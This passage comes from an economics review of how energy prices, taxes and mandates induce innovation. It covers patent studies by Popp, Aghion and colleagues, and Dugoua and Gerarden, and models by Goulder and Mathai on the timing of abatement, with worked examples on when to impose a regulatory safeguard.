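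This method can distinguish three kinds of change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a basic air conditioner costs 400 dollars and one that uses 10 per cent less electricity costs 460. If both prices fall by a quarter, to 300 and 345, technology has improved but has not shifted towards saving energy. If the basic model stays at 400 and the efficient one falls to 430, innovation has shifted towards saving energy, because efficiency now costs 30 dollars extra instead of 60. If both prices stay the same but the manufacturer drops the basic model, average efficiency rises without any innovation.

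In the working-paper version, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) estimate that technical change cut the combined cost of buying and running air conditioners by half, and that of water heaters by about a fifth. The overall rate of improvement did not depend on energy prices or regulation, but its direction responded to prices. As energy got more expensive, the extra cost of building an efficient model fell. The published paper adds that prices affected the direction of improvement for only some products. Higher energy prices also led manufacturers to offer more efficient models from among those they already knew how to make.

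Together, these responses to rising energy prices account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement in the average efficiency of new models in the two decades after 1973. Much of the rest seems to have been autonomous in Hicks's sense, so a government that had waited would still have gotten it.

Minimum efficiency standards raised average efficiency significantly, but banning the worst models does that even if engineers design nothing new. Regulation had no detectable effect on the overall rate of innovation. The evidence that standards changed which products were sold is therefore good, but the evidence that they changed research is weaker. After energy labels became mandatory, the efficiency of new models responded much more strongly to energy prices, presumably because buyers could now see which models would save them money. If so, a regulator can strengthen the incentive to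 improve a safeguard just by making its quality visible to customers.

The study covers only a few household appliances, and its comparison of the years before and after labelling includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time. Catalogues list finished products, so they don't measure how much research went into them or what it cost. Newell and colleagues also did not estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in innovation that follows a 1 per cent change in price. A modeller would need that figure to calculate the effect of a tax.

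### American energy patents from 1970 to 1994

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested whether research follows prices by counting patents. He collected American patents in energy technologies such as solar power, fuel cells and the reuse of industrial waste heat, and dated each by when its application was filed, which is close to when the research took place. He left out patents from foreign inventors and government agencies, whose reasons for doing research might have little to do with American energy prices.

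Popp measured each technology's share of all patents because raw counts would also have reflected changes in overall patenting. According to Popp's 1999 draft, successful domestic applications of all kinds fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then rose to 59,032 by 1990. Using shares cancels out the effect of any change in patent law that affected every field equally.

The first oil crisis visibly increased solar patenting. Inventors applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. But patenting in most energy fields peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices went on rising until 1981. If prices were all that mattered, research should have stayed high for longer.

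Popp's explanation is that inventors were running out of good ideas to build on. Patents list the earlier patents they draw on, so he measured the quality of existing knowledge by estimating how likely later inventors were to cite each year's patents in a field. He adjusted for the patents' age and for changes in citing habits. In most fields this likelihood fell over time. When a field's recent patents were more useful, more new ones followed. In the 1999 draft, a typical year's change in the quality of knowledge altered patenting by 6.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for a typical year's change in energy prices.

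The published estimate of the long-run elasticity is 0.354, so a permanent 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually raises energy's share of patents by about 3.4 per cent, and a permanent doubling raises it by about 28 per cent.

To measure the speed of the response, Popp assumed that inventors base their expectations on past prices and give each year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. On this assumption, 17 per cent of the full response comes in the first year, 61 per cent within five years and 85 per cent within ten. Half of it arrives within 3.7 years, and the average delay is 4.9 years. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, swaps these last two figures, but the weights allow only the order given here. Part of the delay is therefore the time inventors take to believe that a price change will last. A mandate might shorten that part if firms expect the government to enforce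 it, or lengthen it if they doubt that.

Some of the early response may not have been new research. Popp suggests that inventors already knew how to make some of the solar and other supply technologies before 1973 and brought them "off the shelf" once high prices created a market. Applying for a patent is also cheap, and filing early secures an early claim, so inventors tend to apply before doing most of the development work. Either explanation could account for a jump in patents within a year of a price rise, and under neither could a regulator tell from the jump how soon a working product would follow.

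The result also depends heavily on the citation measure. When Popp replaced that measure with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy research. He reasonably explains that inventors use up ideas fastest when prices are high, which a steady trend cannot capture. Even so, the elasticity is doubtful if citations are a poor measure of the quality of knowledge.

*Lessons From Patents* summarises related work in which Popp separated invention from substitution more directly. He matched energy patents to the 13 energy-intensive industries that used them and estimated how much new patents reduced each industry's energy consumption. About a third of the fall in consumption after a price rise came from new technology. The rest came from firms using existing techniques differently, so Binswanger's objection was serious.

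Later work with more countries found a similar figure. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used industry data for 18 OECD countries over 30 years and found that a 10 per cent rise in average energy prices over the previous five years increased green innovations by 3.4 per cent. The ratio of green to other innovations rose by 4.8 per cent, which implies that other innovations fell by a little over 1 per cent. The effect was larger when they allowed a longer lag between prices and innovation.

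### Car makers and the price of fuel

National totals make it hard to isolate the effect of energy prices on energy research, because a recession or a new government may change both and there is only one American economy to observe. No measure of knowledge can solve this problem. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, avoided it by comparing car makers with one another.

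Firms sell in different countries, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to General Motors than to Toyota. Sales figures were unavailable for many small firms, so Aghion and colleagues inferred each firm's markets from where it had patented between 1965 and 1985. If a firm had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices had a weight of two-thirds in its average fuel price and German prices one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The weights came from before the period under study, so later inventions could not affect them.

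They then followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. They counted only "triadic" patents, meaning those taken out in the United States, Europe and Japan. There were 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty triadic patents between 1978 and 2005.

The statistical model relates each firm's patents to the previous year's fuel price, the firm's own stock of earlier patents, and the patent stocks of other firms in the countries where its inventors work. It also controls for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. The main estimates are elasticities.

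| A 1 per cent increase in | Percentage change in clean patents | Percentage change in dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Firm's own clean patents | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Firm's own dirty patents | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Other firms' clean patents nearby | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Other firms' dirty patents nearby | −0.17 | 0.15 |

A 10 per cent higher fuel price is associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. The theory predicts this pattern for substitutes, and the association is much stronger than Popp's elasticity. But Popp's elasticity covers a whole field's share of national patents, while this estimate compares more exposed firms with less exposed firms in the same year. If expensive fuel led every car maker to increase clean research equally, the comparison would not detect the increase. It would also count projects as extra when an exposed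 firm merely took over work that a rival would have done.

The other rows are evidence of path dependence. Firms with many dirty patents go on to produce more of them, and so do firms whose engineers work in countries with a lot of dirty research. Past dirty research also increases clean research, perhaps because some engineering knowledge is useful for both, but only a quarter as much as it increases further dirty research.

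The coefficients imply that if the dirty stock were 10 per cent larger, both inside a firm and among its neighbours, the firm would produce about 7 per cent more new dirty patents and almost the same number of clean ones. Because new dirty patents rise less than proportionately with the stock, these estimates imply that, with everything else constant, a lead in dirty knowledge would settle at a level that depends on prices, instead of widening for ever as in the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues. That makes delay less dangerous than in the model, although the lead would shrink slowly. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats all firms as alike and some of the coefficients on other firms' patents are imprecise.

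Aghion and colleagues also simulate how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty. Their fuel price elasticities give a rough idea of the size. By 2005 inventors were filing about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, and the elasticities imply that they would have filed about 83 of each if fuel had been 40 per cent more expensive. The total stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only some years later, because the stocks include the mostly dirty patents of earlier years. The estimates also come from much smaller variation in fuel prices, typically about 11 per cent once permanent differences between countries and worldwide changes are removed.

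Many of the dirty patents were for engines that burn less fuel, and Aghion and colleagues call these patents grey. The inventions resemble safeguards that a firm adds to an existing product. Higher fuel prices encourage this research by making each litre saved worth more, but discourage it by shrinking the market for cars with combustion engines. The estimated elasticity of grey patents with respect to fuel prices is 0.28, compared with 0.85 for clean patents and −0.83 for purely dirty ones. A higher price on a harm thus encourages improvements that make a harmful product less harmful, but much less than it encourages replacements for the product.

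Neither public research subsidies nor emission rules had a detectable effect on clean patents. The result for emission rules is weaker evidence against mandates than it seems, because the index of rules measured limits on exhaust pollutants. Manufacturers could meet those limits with a better petrol engine, so they had no particular reason to do more research on electric cars.

### What patent counts miss

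Patents are useful for this kind of research because each one records what was invented, by whom, where and when. Spending on research and development, by contrast, is rarely broken down by technology, and many smaller firms do not publish it at all. But a patent is a legal claim, which economists use as a proxy for what they would like to measure.

Most patents are worth very little, while a few are extremely valuable. Counting them equally therefore measures the effect on the average patent, but a regulator may be waiting for one particular breakthrough. Counting only triadic patents removes many of the worthless ones, because inventors pay for protection in three places only when they expect a return. Another remedy is to weight patents by citations, and Aghion and colleagues report that their results hold when they do this.

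Firms also keep some inventions secret, because competitors can learn from a patent application how an invention works. How much firms rely on secrecy varies by industry. Aghion and colleagues cite a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories in which cars ranked among the three industries where patents protected inventions best. Patent counts are therefore a better measure of research on cars than of research in an industry that relies on secrecy or publishes its methods freely. Most studies follow changes within one industry or firm, so constant differences in patenting between industries don't distort their results, but a new tax or rule that changes how willing firms are to patent would.

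Learning by doing hardly appears in patents either. If workers can install a filter in half the time after fitting a hundred of them, the cost of the safeguard falls without anyone filing a patent. A patent also doesn't show whether anyone adopted the invention or how much it lowered the cost of compliance, so a price rise could double the number of patents on a safeguard and leave it almost as expensive as before.

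### Specialists, newcomers and people who switch

In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, scientists move from dirty to clean research almost at once. Dugoua and Gerarden started from this result in their study of individual inventors, but objected that people need years to train in a field. Their paper, *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025.

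One study tracked the careers of 873,256 inventors with patents in electricity generation. Patent offices record names but give inventors no identity numbers, so the study had to match names across applications, which inevitably produces some errors. It used the price of natural gas to measure incentives, because wind, solar and nuclear power become more competitive when gas is expensive. Gas is costly to transport, so its price differs greatly between regions. In 2009, for example, shale drilling made gas much cheaper in North America but not elsewhere.

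Most energy inventors were specialists. According to the 2023 working paper, in an average year 30 per cent had recently patented only in clean energy, 60 per cent only in dirty or grey energy, and 10 per cent in both. About half of clean patents came from people without an earlier clean patent, but very few of these newcomers came from fossil fuels.

To find out who responds when gas prices rise, Dugoua and Gerarden estimated how many more patents existing clean inventors file, and how many more people file a first clean patent, in the three years after a price change. They then calculated the effect over ten years of a 54 per cent rise in the gas price, which is what a charge of 51 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide would add to the average price.

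| Inventor's earlier patents | Share of clean patents, all years (%) | Elasticity over three years | Share of the extra clean patents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 46 | 0.51 to 0.65 | 71 |
| None | 32 | 0.62 | 23 |
| Outside energy | 19 | −0.06 | −1 |
| Dirty or grey energy only | 4 | 0.46 | 7 |

(The elasticity in the first row refers to patents, and in the other rows to the number of people who enter.)

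In total, clean patents rise by 26 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the increase comes from inventors already in the field. Inventors from fossil fuels respond quite strongly to price changes, with an elasticity of 0.46, but so few of them normally move into clean technology that even a large percentage increase adds little to the total. Inventors from outside the energy industry show no detectable response.

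This confirms that research follows prices, but it weakens the idea that a government can transfer researchers from one technology to the other. It supports Nowzohour's assumption that switching fields is costly, although here most of the adjustment happens without anyone switching. The same elasticity also implies less additional research in a smaller field. A 26 per cent increase adds 2,600 patents a year in a field that produces 10,000, but only 26 in a field that produces 100. If existing specialists do most of the extra work, a safeguard that few people study cannot improve quickly, however strong the incentive.

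The ten-year horizon probably understates the role of newcomers. A student who chooses a degree because clean energy looks promising may not file a patent for a decade. Much of the price variation behind the estimates also comes from the shale boom, when North American gas got cheaper, while the calculation concerns gas getting more expensive. Patenting may respond more slowly to a price rise than to a fall, because existing inventors can file fewer patents soon after their field becomes less profitable, but training new inventors when it becomes more profitable takes longer. When Dugoua and Gerarden used only the shale episode, the elasticity for existing inventors was 0.51 in the simplest version and 0.30 after allowing for how long each had been patenting. Giving more weight to frequently cited patents raised these figures to 0.96 and 0.70, which is some reassurance that the patents that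 respond to prices are not mainly worthless.

### Why a price response does not make early action cheap

All these studies except the one on appliances estimate how many more patents follow a higher price. None of them measures what a government gains by raising the price now instead of in ten years. To estimate that gain from the patent results, the government would also need to know how much each patent lowers costs, what the researchers would otherwise have done, and who pays the higher price in the meantime.

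Suppose a safeguard's cost would fall by 10 per cent over five years without any policy, and that the fall is proportional to the number of patents. With Popp's elasticity, a policy that doubled the reward for the research would increase the fall to less than 13 per cent, even if inventors responded immediately. With the elasticity for clean cars, the fall would be nearly 20 per cent. The smaller increase would rarely justify making every firm pay twice as much for five years, but the larger one might if the safeguard were going to be used for decades. Both elasticities are well above zero, so showing that research responds to prices is not enough to establish whether the policy is worthwhile.

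Popp estimated that the median patent in his energy-intensive industries saved 14.5 million dollars of energy in the long run. Firms spent an average of 2.25 million dollars on research for each patent. This apparently excellent return may not be typical, because these were industries where large savings were likely. His finding of diminishing returns also implies that a sudden increase in research would produce less valuable patents than the ones he observed. If ideas run out for a while and then recover after a discovery elsewhere, spreading the research over a longer period could give better results than a rush at the start.

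The extra clean research was also accompanied by less research elsewhere, a loss that patent counts do not show directly. Higher fuel prices reduced patents on ordinary engines, and in the study by Ley and colleagues other innovations fell slightly as green ones rose. Over its whole period, the car study counted nearly three times as many dirty patents as clean ones, so a 6 per cent fall in dirty patents is a larger number of patents than a 10 per cent rise in clean ones.

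If more than half of the research response to prices comes within five years, a regulator who is unsure whether a safeguard will be needed can wait and still expect researchers to react fairly soon. But that speed depends on having people ready to do the work. Dugoua and Gerarden conclude that governments should consider increasing the supply of clean inventors. Training takes long enough that it has to start well before the demand arrives. This favours early spending on education over an early mandate, unless people need a guaranteed market to persuade them to enter the field.

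A mandate also gives inventors a different incentive from a price. When energy is expensive, every further saving is worth money, so an inventor who halves a car's fuel use earns more than one who cuts it by a tenth. Under a fixed standard, an inventor profits from finding the least costly way to comply but earns nothing extra for exceeding the standard. The elasticities therefore apply most directly to taxes, and a regulator who wants to use them for a mandate has to assume that firms will respond to compliance costs as they do to fuel costs.

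## Carbon abatement: models in which waiting for cheaper techniques can pay

The patent studies show that research responds to prices, usually over several years. A regulator must still decide whether firms should install an expensive safeguard during those years or wait for research to lower its cost. Economists have debated the same choice about cutting carbon dioxide emissions since the 1990s. *Induced technological change and climate policy* (Goulder 2004), a report for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, describes the two sides. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds argued in 1996 that governments should make only modest cuts at first, because better techniques would make later cuts cheaper. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade argued that early cuts would give firms the experience that lowers costs.

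Goulder thinks people in this debate often confused autonomous progress, which would happen anyway, with induced progress, which policy causes. A government that waits gets only autonomous progress unless it acts in the meantime, such as by paying for research or announcing a future rule.

### A planner who chooses abatement and knowledge

Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, put both arguments into one model. An imaginary planner has to keep the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air below a ceiling from a certain date onwards, at the lowest total cost. Each year the planner chooses how much to abate. Abatement gets cheaper as knowledge accumulates, and knowledge comes from research in one version of the model and from learning by doing in the other. (Goulder and Mathai also solve both versions without a ceiling. The planner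 then weighs the cost of abatement against the damage from climate change.)

Schwoon and Tol, in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, set out the equations before extending them. In the research version, the planner minimises the sum over time, discounted to today, of

C(A, H) + p(I) × I

where C is the cost of abatement, A is the amount of abatement, H is the stock of knowledge, I is research and p(I) is the price of a unit of research. That price rises as the planner buys more, because researchers have to leave other work. Knowledge grows each year by

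αH + k × Ψ(I, H)

The first term is progress that would happen anyway, and the second is progress that research adds. The number k sets how strongly policy can speed up progress, so comparing k = 0 with a positive k isolates the effect of induced innovation. In the learning version, the planner has no research budget, and Ψ depends on abatement A instead of research I.

A tonne emitted today makes the ceiling harder to meet later. Write τ for the cost of that extra difficulty, which is also the right carbon tax if the market has no other failures. In the research version, the planner abates until the last tonne costs as much to avoid as it would cost to emit:

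C_A = τ

In the learning version, the condition is

C_A = τ + μ × k × Ψ_A

where Ψ_A is the effect of one more tonne of abatement on learning and μ is the value of a unit of knowledge. The planner will pay more than τ to avoid a tonne, because the work also teaches firms something.

### Why research delays abatement and learning may not

Suppose k rises above zero in the research version. Future abatement gets cheaper, so a tonne emitted today costs less to make up for later and τ falls, which reduces abatement. Accumulating knowledge also makes each tonne cheaper to avoid, which increases abatement. But in the first year research has not yet produced anything, so only the fall in τ matters, and the planner abates less than with k at zero, or the same amount. The ceiling has not changed, so the planner makes up the difference later.

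Learning by doing lowers τ in the same way, but it also makes every tonne avoided today more valuable because of the experience gained. In theory, either effect could be larger.

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. A planner has to avoid 10 tonnes of emissions, some now and some later. Avoiding A tonnes costs A² now, and the same later if technology does not improve. Research would halve the later cost. With learning, each tonne avoided now cuts the later cost by 10 per cent of its original level. The table shows how many of the 10 tonnes the planner avoids now, ignoring the cost of the research.

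| | Later costs count in full | Later costs count a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Progress from research | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Progress from learning by doing | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Research reduces early abatement in both columns. Learning reduces it in the first column and increases it in the second, where the planner had intended to avoid 8 of the 10 tonnes later. With so much work still to come, a lower cost per tonne is worth more, so it pays to gain a little more experience first. (Discounting at 5 per cent a year makes costs count a quarter as much after about 28 years.)

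In the research version, the planner delays abatement mainly because it is getting cheaper, and it matters little whether research is the cause. *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2024) compares this version with a model in which costs fall without any research. If costs follow the same path in both models and research spending is small relative to the economy, the best carbon tax and emissions are also the same. But in the research version somebody has to start the research early, so the planner acts immediately even though firms do not yet install anything.

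### Why timing changed little in the simulations

Goulder and Mathai found that induced innovation had a very weak effect on timing when they put numbers into the model. When the planner had to meet a ceiling, it moved some abatement into the future, but Goulder describes the difference as almost imperceptible. Induced innovation had a much larger effect on costs. It lowered the cost of abatement by about 30 per cent for a ceiling of 550 parts per million by 2200, by 51 per cent for a ceiling of 350, and by 7 per cent for one of 838.

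A rough calculation suggests why a saving of 30 per cent barely affects timing. In the cost function that Schwoon and Tol take from Goulder and Mathai, the cost of the last tonne is roughly proportional to A²/H as long as abatement is a small share of emissions. The best amount of abatement therefore rises with the square root of τ × H. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, τ grows by at least 5 per cent a year until the ceiling binds, or more than elevenfold in fifty years, which alone more than triples abatement. Enough extra knowledge to cut costs by 30 per cent raises abatement by only about another 20 per cent. Discounting had already led the planner to leave most abatement until later.

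Schwoon and Tol, however, say that learning by doing strongly increases early abatement in the same simulations. The two descriptions are probably compatible. The planner cuts emissions by only about 0.8 per cent in the first year with a ceiling and about 0.48 per cent without one, so even a large percentage increase in early abatement would hardly show over two centuries.

Without a ceiling, induced innovation can also change the total amount of abatement. In the 1998 working paper this effect is generally small, but in the published version it can be large, especially with learning by doing. In the main case without a ceiling, induced innovation through research brought modest savings, lowering abatement costs by 2.3 per cent and raising the policy's net benefit by 0.7 per cent.

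Later work has found that the source of progress can matter more. Coppens and colleagues estimated how quickly abatement gets cheaper from more than 700 scenarios, then solved their own model twice, once with costs that fell without any policy and once with costs that fell only through learning from use. At the start, firms should pay 73 dollars more to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide in the run with learning, almost entirely because the government should subsidise the experience they gain. A regulator who mistakes learning for progress that would happen anyway could therefore require much too little abatement at the start.

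### When the government cannot subsidise the research

Goulder and Mathai's planner can order research directly, but a real government has to persuade firms to do it and may have only one policy instrument. Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl (2007), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy; Interaction Between Environmental Taxes and Innovation Externalities*, asked whether research still justifies delay in that case.

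Gerlagh and colleagues had another reason, which they credit to Pade and Greaker, to doubt Goulder and Mathai's comparison. Goulder and Mathai added induced innovation to the progress already in their model, which lowered future abatement costs. The planner would have delayed some abatement whatever had lowered those costs. Gerlagh and colleagues instead tracked how the gap between the best carbon tax and the harm from a tonne of emissions changed over time.

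In their research model, inventors sell patents to the manufacturers of abatement equipment. A patent lasts for one period, and then anyone can use the invention freely. A government that could subsidise both the research and the equipment would set the carbon tax equal to the harm from a tonne of emissions and use the subsidies to correct the market for inventions. Gerlagh and colleagues doubt that governments can target these subsidies precisely, because it is hard to single out environmental research inside a firm, so they also solve the model for a government that can only tax emissions.

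That government should set the tax above the harm, in the proportion

tax / harm per tonne = 1 + c × (value of knowledge / value of current abatement)

where c is a positive constant. In a young industry firms abate little, but knowledge is valuable because they will abate much more later. The ratio on the right is therefore large at first and falls as the industry matures. The tax has to create customers for inventions that a subsidy would otherwise have paid for.

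The learning model leads to a rule of the same form. Gerlagh and colleagues prove that, with suitably matched parameters, the two models give the same taxes and abatement in every period. This is because patents are short-lived. An inventor earns nothing from a technique that firms will not use until its patent has expired, so private research, like learning by doing, requires early use. Much of the difference between the two kinds of model therefore comes from their assumptions about what the government can subsidise.

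In Gerlagh and colleagues' simulation of climate policy, the carbon tax starts at about twice the harm from a tonne of emissions, and the ratio then falls steadily. Abatement changes much less than the tax does. They compared this tax-only policy with one that also subsidised research and allowed the same total damage, discounted to today. With the subsidies, clean energy use started slightly lower, because research came first, and caught up around 2040. So the case for early action returns when the government cannot subsidise research, but in this simulation it changes the early use of clean energy only a little.

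The lack of a subsidy also makes the whole policy more expensive. In Gerlagh and colleagues' model, a government that had all the instruments and could choose how much damage to allow expanded clean energy faster than one with only a tax, even though it set a lower tax. A regulator who can only issue mandates has a reason to start them earlier than one who can also fund research, but should expect to get less for the money.

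Some governments are in the opposite position. Goulder reports that the Clinton administration spent about 800 million dollars a year on research grants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or oil consumption but introduced no tax or cap on emissions.

Acemoglu and colleagues warned against delaying research, whereas Goulder and Mathai's planner delays only abatement. A government can accept both conclusions by subsidising research now and requiring most of the abatement later.

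### Three schedules for the same mandate

A mandate has an announcement date, when firms learn they will have to comply, and a binding date, when they must. The announcement can prompt firms to start research, but most of the compliance costs begin, and the harm ends, on the binding date.

Suppose a safeguard costs 20 per cent of a firm's operating cost today. Its cost falls by 10 per cent a year, or by 30 per cent a year once firms expect to need it. A regulator can require it now, require it in three years without warning, or announce now that it will be compulsory in three years. In the last case, firms are certain the regulator will keep to the date. The table gives the cost of compliance in points, where one point is 1 per cent of a year's operating cost.

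| Year | Mandate now | Unannounced mandate after three years | Mandate announced now, binding after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Total | 58.8 | 31.9 | 15.0 |

The mandate that begins now is the most expensive, but it prevents three more years of harm. It costs 26.9 points more than the unannounced mandate, so it is better than that one if the harm exceeds about 9.0 points a year. It costs 43.8 points more than the announced mandate, so to be better than that one, the harm has to exceed 14.6 points a year. If the harm is 12 points a year, a regulator who compares the immediate mandate only with the unannounced one will require the safeguard now, although announcing it for year four would be better.

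The six-year limit affects only one of these thresholds. If costs keep falling in the same way indefinitely, that threshold drops from 9.0 to about 6.0 points, because after an unannounced mandate firms start their research late and keep paying more than they would have after an early mandate. The other threshold stays at 14.6, because from year four onwards firms pay the same whether the regulator requires the safeguard now or only announces it.

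These totals leave out the cost of research. That omission doesn't affect the comparison between the immediate and the announced mandate if both cause the same research. But the announced mandate causes three more years of research than the unannounced one and saves 16.9 points of compliance costs, so the announcement is worthwhile only if the extra research costs less than about 5.6 points a year.

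Now suppose that the safeguard gets cheaper only when firms use it, by 30 per cent for each year of use. An immediate mandate still costs 58.8 points. A mandate that starts in year four costs 20, 14 and 9.8 points in the remaining years, or 43.8 in total. Announcing it in advance does not change that total, because firms learn nothing until they install the safeguard.

Over six years, acting now costs 15.0 points more than waiting, so a harm of about 5.0 points a year would justify it. Even this figure is too high for a permanent mandate. Waiting only postpones the same costs by three years, and the saving of 15.0 points appears because the last of them fall after year six. Over a long period, the gain from waiting is only the interest on the postponed costs. At an annual interest rate of 5 per cent, a harm of about 2.9 points a year would justify acting now.

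A regulator might also get the experience more cheaply by requiring only some firms to start. If one-tenth of firms could teach the rest as much as they would all learn from three years of general use, those three years would cost an average of 4.4 points per firm instead of 43.8. In practice, a tenth of the firms would probably learn less than all of them would, since costs tend to fall with total use.

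### Announcing a carbon tax ten years ahead

Goulder simulated a carbon tax announced in advance and one imposed without warning. He used a model of the American economy that he had built with Stephen Schneider, in which technology improves through research rather than learning by doing. In one run, a tax of 25 dollars per tonne took effect in 2010 without warning. In the other, firms learned in 2000 that the tax would start in 2010. At 25 dollars, the announced tax would have reduced emissions more than the surprise tax, so Goulder lowered the announced rate until total emissions were the same in both runs.

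The surprise tax cost the economy 272.8 billion dollars over the century, discounted to its start, and the announced tax cost 181.2 billion, or 34 per cent less. With ten years' notice, producers of alternative energy began extra research immediately, and fossil fuel producers began to cut theirs. Both saved money by adjusting gradually, because in the model a firm that doubles its purchases of new equipment in one year pays more than twice as much, and the cost of hiring researchers rises in the same way.

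The announcement imposed some costs on the economy before 2010. The 34 per cent also includes savings on ordinary equipment, so it overstates the contribution of earlier research alone. Goulder regards the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since economists know little about how steeply adjustment costs rise as adjustment speeds up.

Goulder's simulation also assumes that firms believe the announcement. If they ignored it completely, the announced mandate in the example would cost 31.9 points instead of 15.0. He therefore expects a commitment in legislation to save more than a pledge that does not bind the government.

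Patent terms also limit how far in advance announcing a mandate can encourage private research. An inventor with a new twenty-year patent has seventeen years of protected sales if the mandate binds in three years, but only two if it binds in eighteen. Publicly funded research doesn't depend on those sales, so it is a better way to prepare for a distant mandate.

### What the models leave out

Goulder and Mathai's planner knows what each unit of research will achieve, but in reality research can fail. Suppose the research in the example has an even chance of failing, and that if it fails, the safeguard's cost falls by only 10 per cent a year throughout. An immediate mandate then costs 76.3 points on average, and the announced one costs 27.3. The harm needed to justify acting immediately rises from 14.6 to 16.3 points a year, because firms may have to pay for an expensive safeguard for longer.

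If the research fails, the regulator may also have reason to cancel the mandate. Suppose the harm is 10 points a year. Once the research has failed, requiring the safeguard in years four to six costs 39.5 points and prevents 30 points of harm. A regulator who had waited could drop the mandate, but one who had acted immediately would already have made firms pay 54.2 points. However, if firms expect the regulator to cancel the mandate when the research fails, they have less reason to make the research succeed.

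This calculation assumes that a technique's chance of success does not depend on its use. If firms can find out whether a technique works only by trying it, uncertainty can favour an early start. *The Role of Abatement, Technology Policies, and Negative Emission Strategies* describes a model in which progress is partly random but becomes more likely with both abatement and public research. In that model, making induced innovation more effective could raise or lower early abatement. The best policy almost always cut emissions by 50 to 100 per cent by 2050, so uncertain research did not justify postponing most of the cuts beyond then.

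Goulder and Mathai's planner can also change abatement instantly. Schwoon and Tol point out that refrigerators and cars last at least ten years and power plants and grids thirty to fifty, so rapid change means scrapping equipment that still works. They added a penalty for changing abatement quickly, which made up about a third of total costs in their main case. The planner then started with more abatement to avoid a rush later. This effect was stronger than the delay caused by research, and it meant that learning by doing could add little to early abatement. For a mandate on long-lived equipment, this is a reason to cover new equipment first and old equipment as it wears out.

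The benefit of waiting also depends on how experience lowers costs. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) notes that most models let learning cut the cost of abatement by a percentage, and that this leads to delay. Goulder and Mathai's model makes this assumption. A percentage cut saves most on the most expensive tonnes, so the planner leaves those until later. If experience instead takes a fixed sum off the cost of each tonne, the total saving from learning is the same whenever the planner abates, apart from discounting, so learning gives no reason to wait.

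Another open question is whether progress gets easier or harder as knowledge accumulates. Coppens and colleagues observe that progress gets easier in most models of directed technical change, and that these models cannot reproduce how the costs of real technologies have fallen with use. Popp's evidence that energy inventors ran short of good ideas also suggests that progress can get harder. The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* acknowledged that economists had no adequate theory of how policy changes technology.

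Many models used to advise governments assume that costs will fall whatever the policy. Coppens and colleagues surveyed 22 families of climate models and found that in most of them technical change did not depend on policy. Where technical change came from learning by doing, modellers often ignored the learning when they calculated how much to abate early. Advice to wait that is based on such a model therefore relies on cost reductions that waiting might prevent.

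Finally, carbon dioxide is unusually suited to waiting. Warming depends on total emissions over time, so a planner can emit an extra tonne now and offset it by avoiding one later. Most safeguards prevent harm that nobody can offset later. If a machine injures people while the regulator waits for a cheaper guard, installing the guard afterwards does not help them. The example counts this harm year by year but assumes the regulator already knows its size, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

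## Permits, compliance costs and a labour-law threshold: tests of regulation itself

When energy gets more expensive, anyone who finds a way to save it can sell the idea. A rule may not reward inventors so reliably. If it prescribes a method of compliance, a better method will find no buyers, and if firms have to pay for compliance out of their research budgets, they may do less other research. The response of patents to energy prices therefore doesn't show how much research a mandate will cause, and some economists have studied rules directly.

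### What each kind of rule rewards

Suppose that each year a plant produces 100 tonnes of a pollutant and spends 2,000 dollars on a filter that removes 40 tonnes. An inventor might offer the owner the same filter at half the price, a better filter at the same price, or a different process. The table shows how many dollars a year the plant would save with each invention.

| Invention | Tax of 60 dollars a tonne | Limit of 60 tonnes a year | Rule requiring this type of filter |
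|---|---|---|---|
| The same filter for 1,000 dollars | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A filter of the same type that removes 60 tonnes, for 2,000 dollars | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| A different process that removes 40 tonnes, for 500 dollars | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

A tradable permit allows a firm to emit one tonne, and firms can buy and sell these permits. At 60 dollars each, permits give the same rewards as the tax, because the plant can sell any it doesn't need. The most valuable invention is worth nothing under the rule requiring the filter.

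Many real rules fall between the last two columns. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) explain in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* that American emission standards rarely name a technique, but officials often base the limit on what a particular technique can achieve. A firm that uses that technique gets its permit more easily and may face less scrutiny. An inventor with a different technique has to persuade customers to accept a legal risk as well as buy a new machine.

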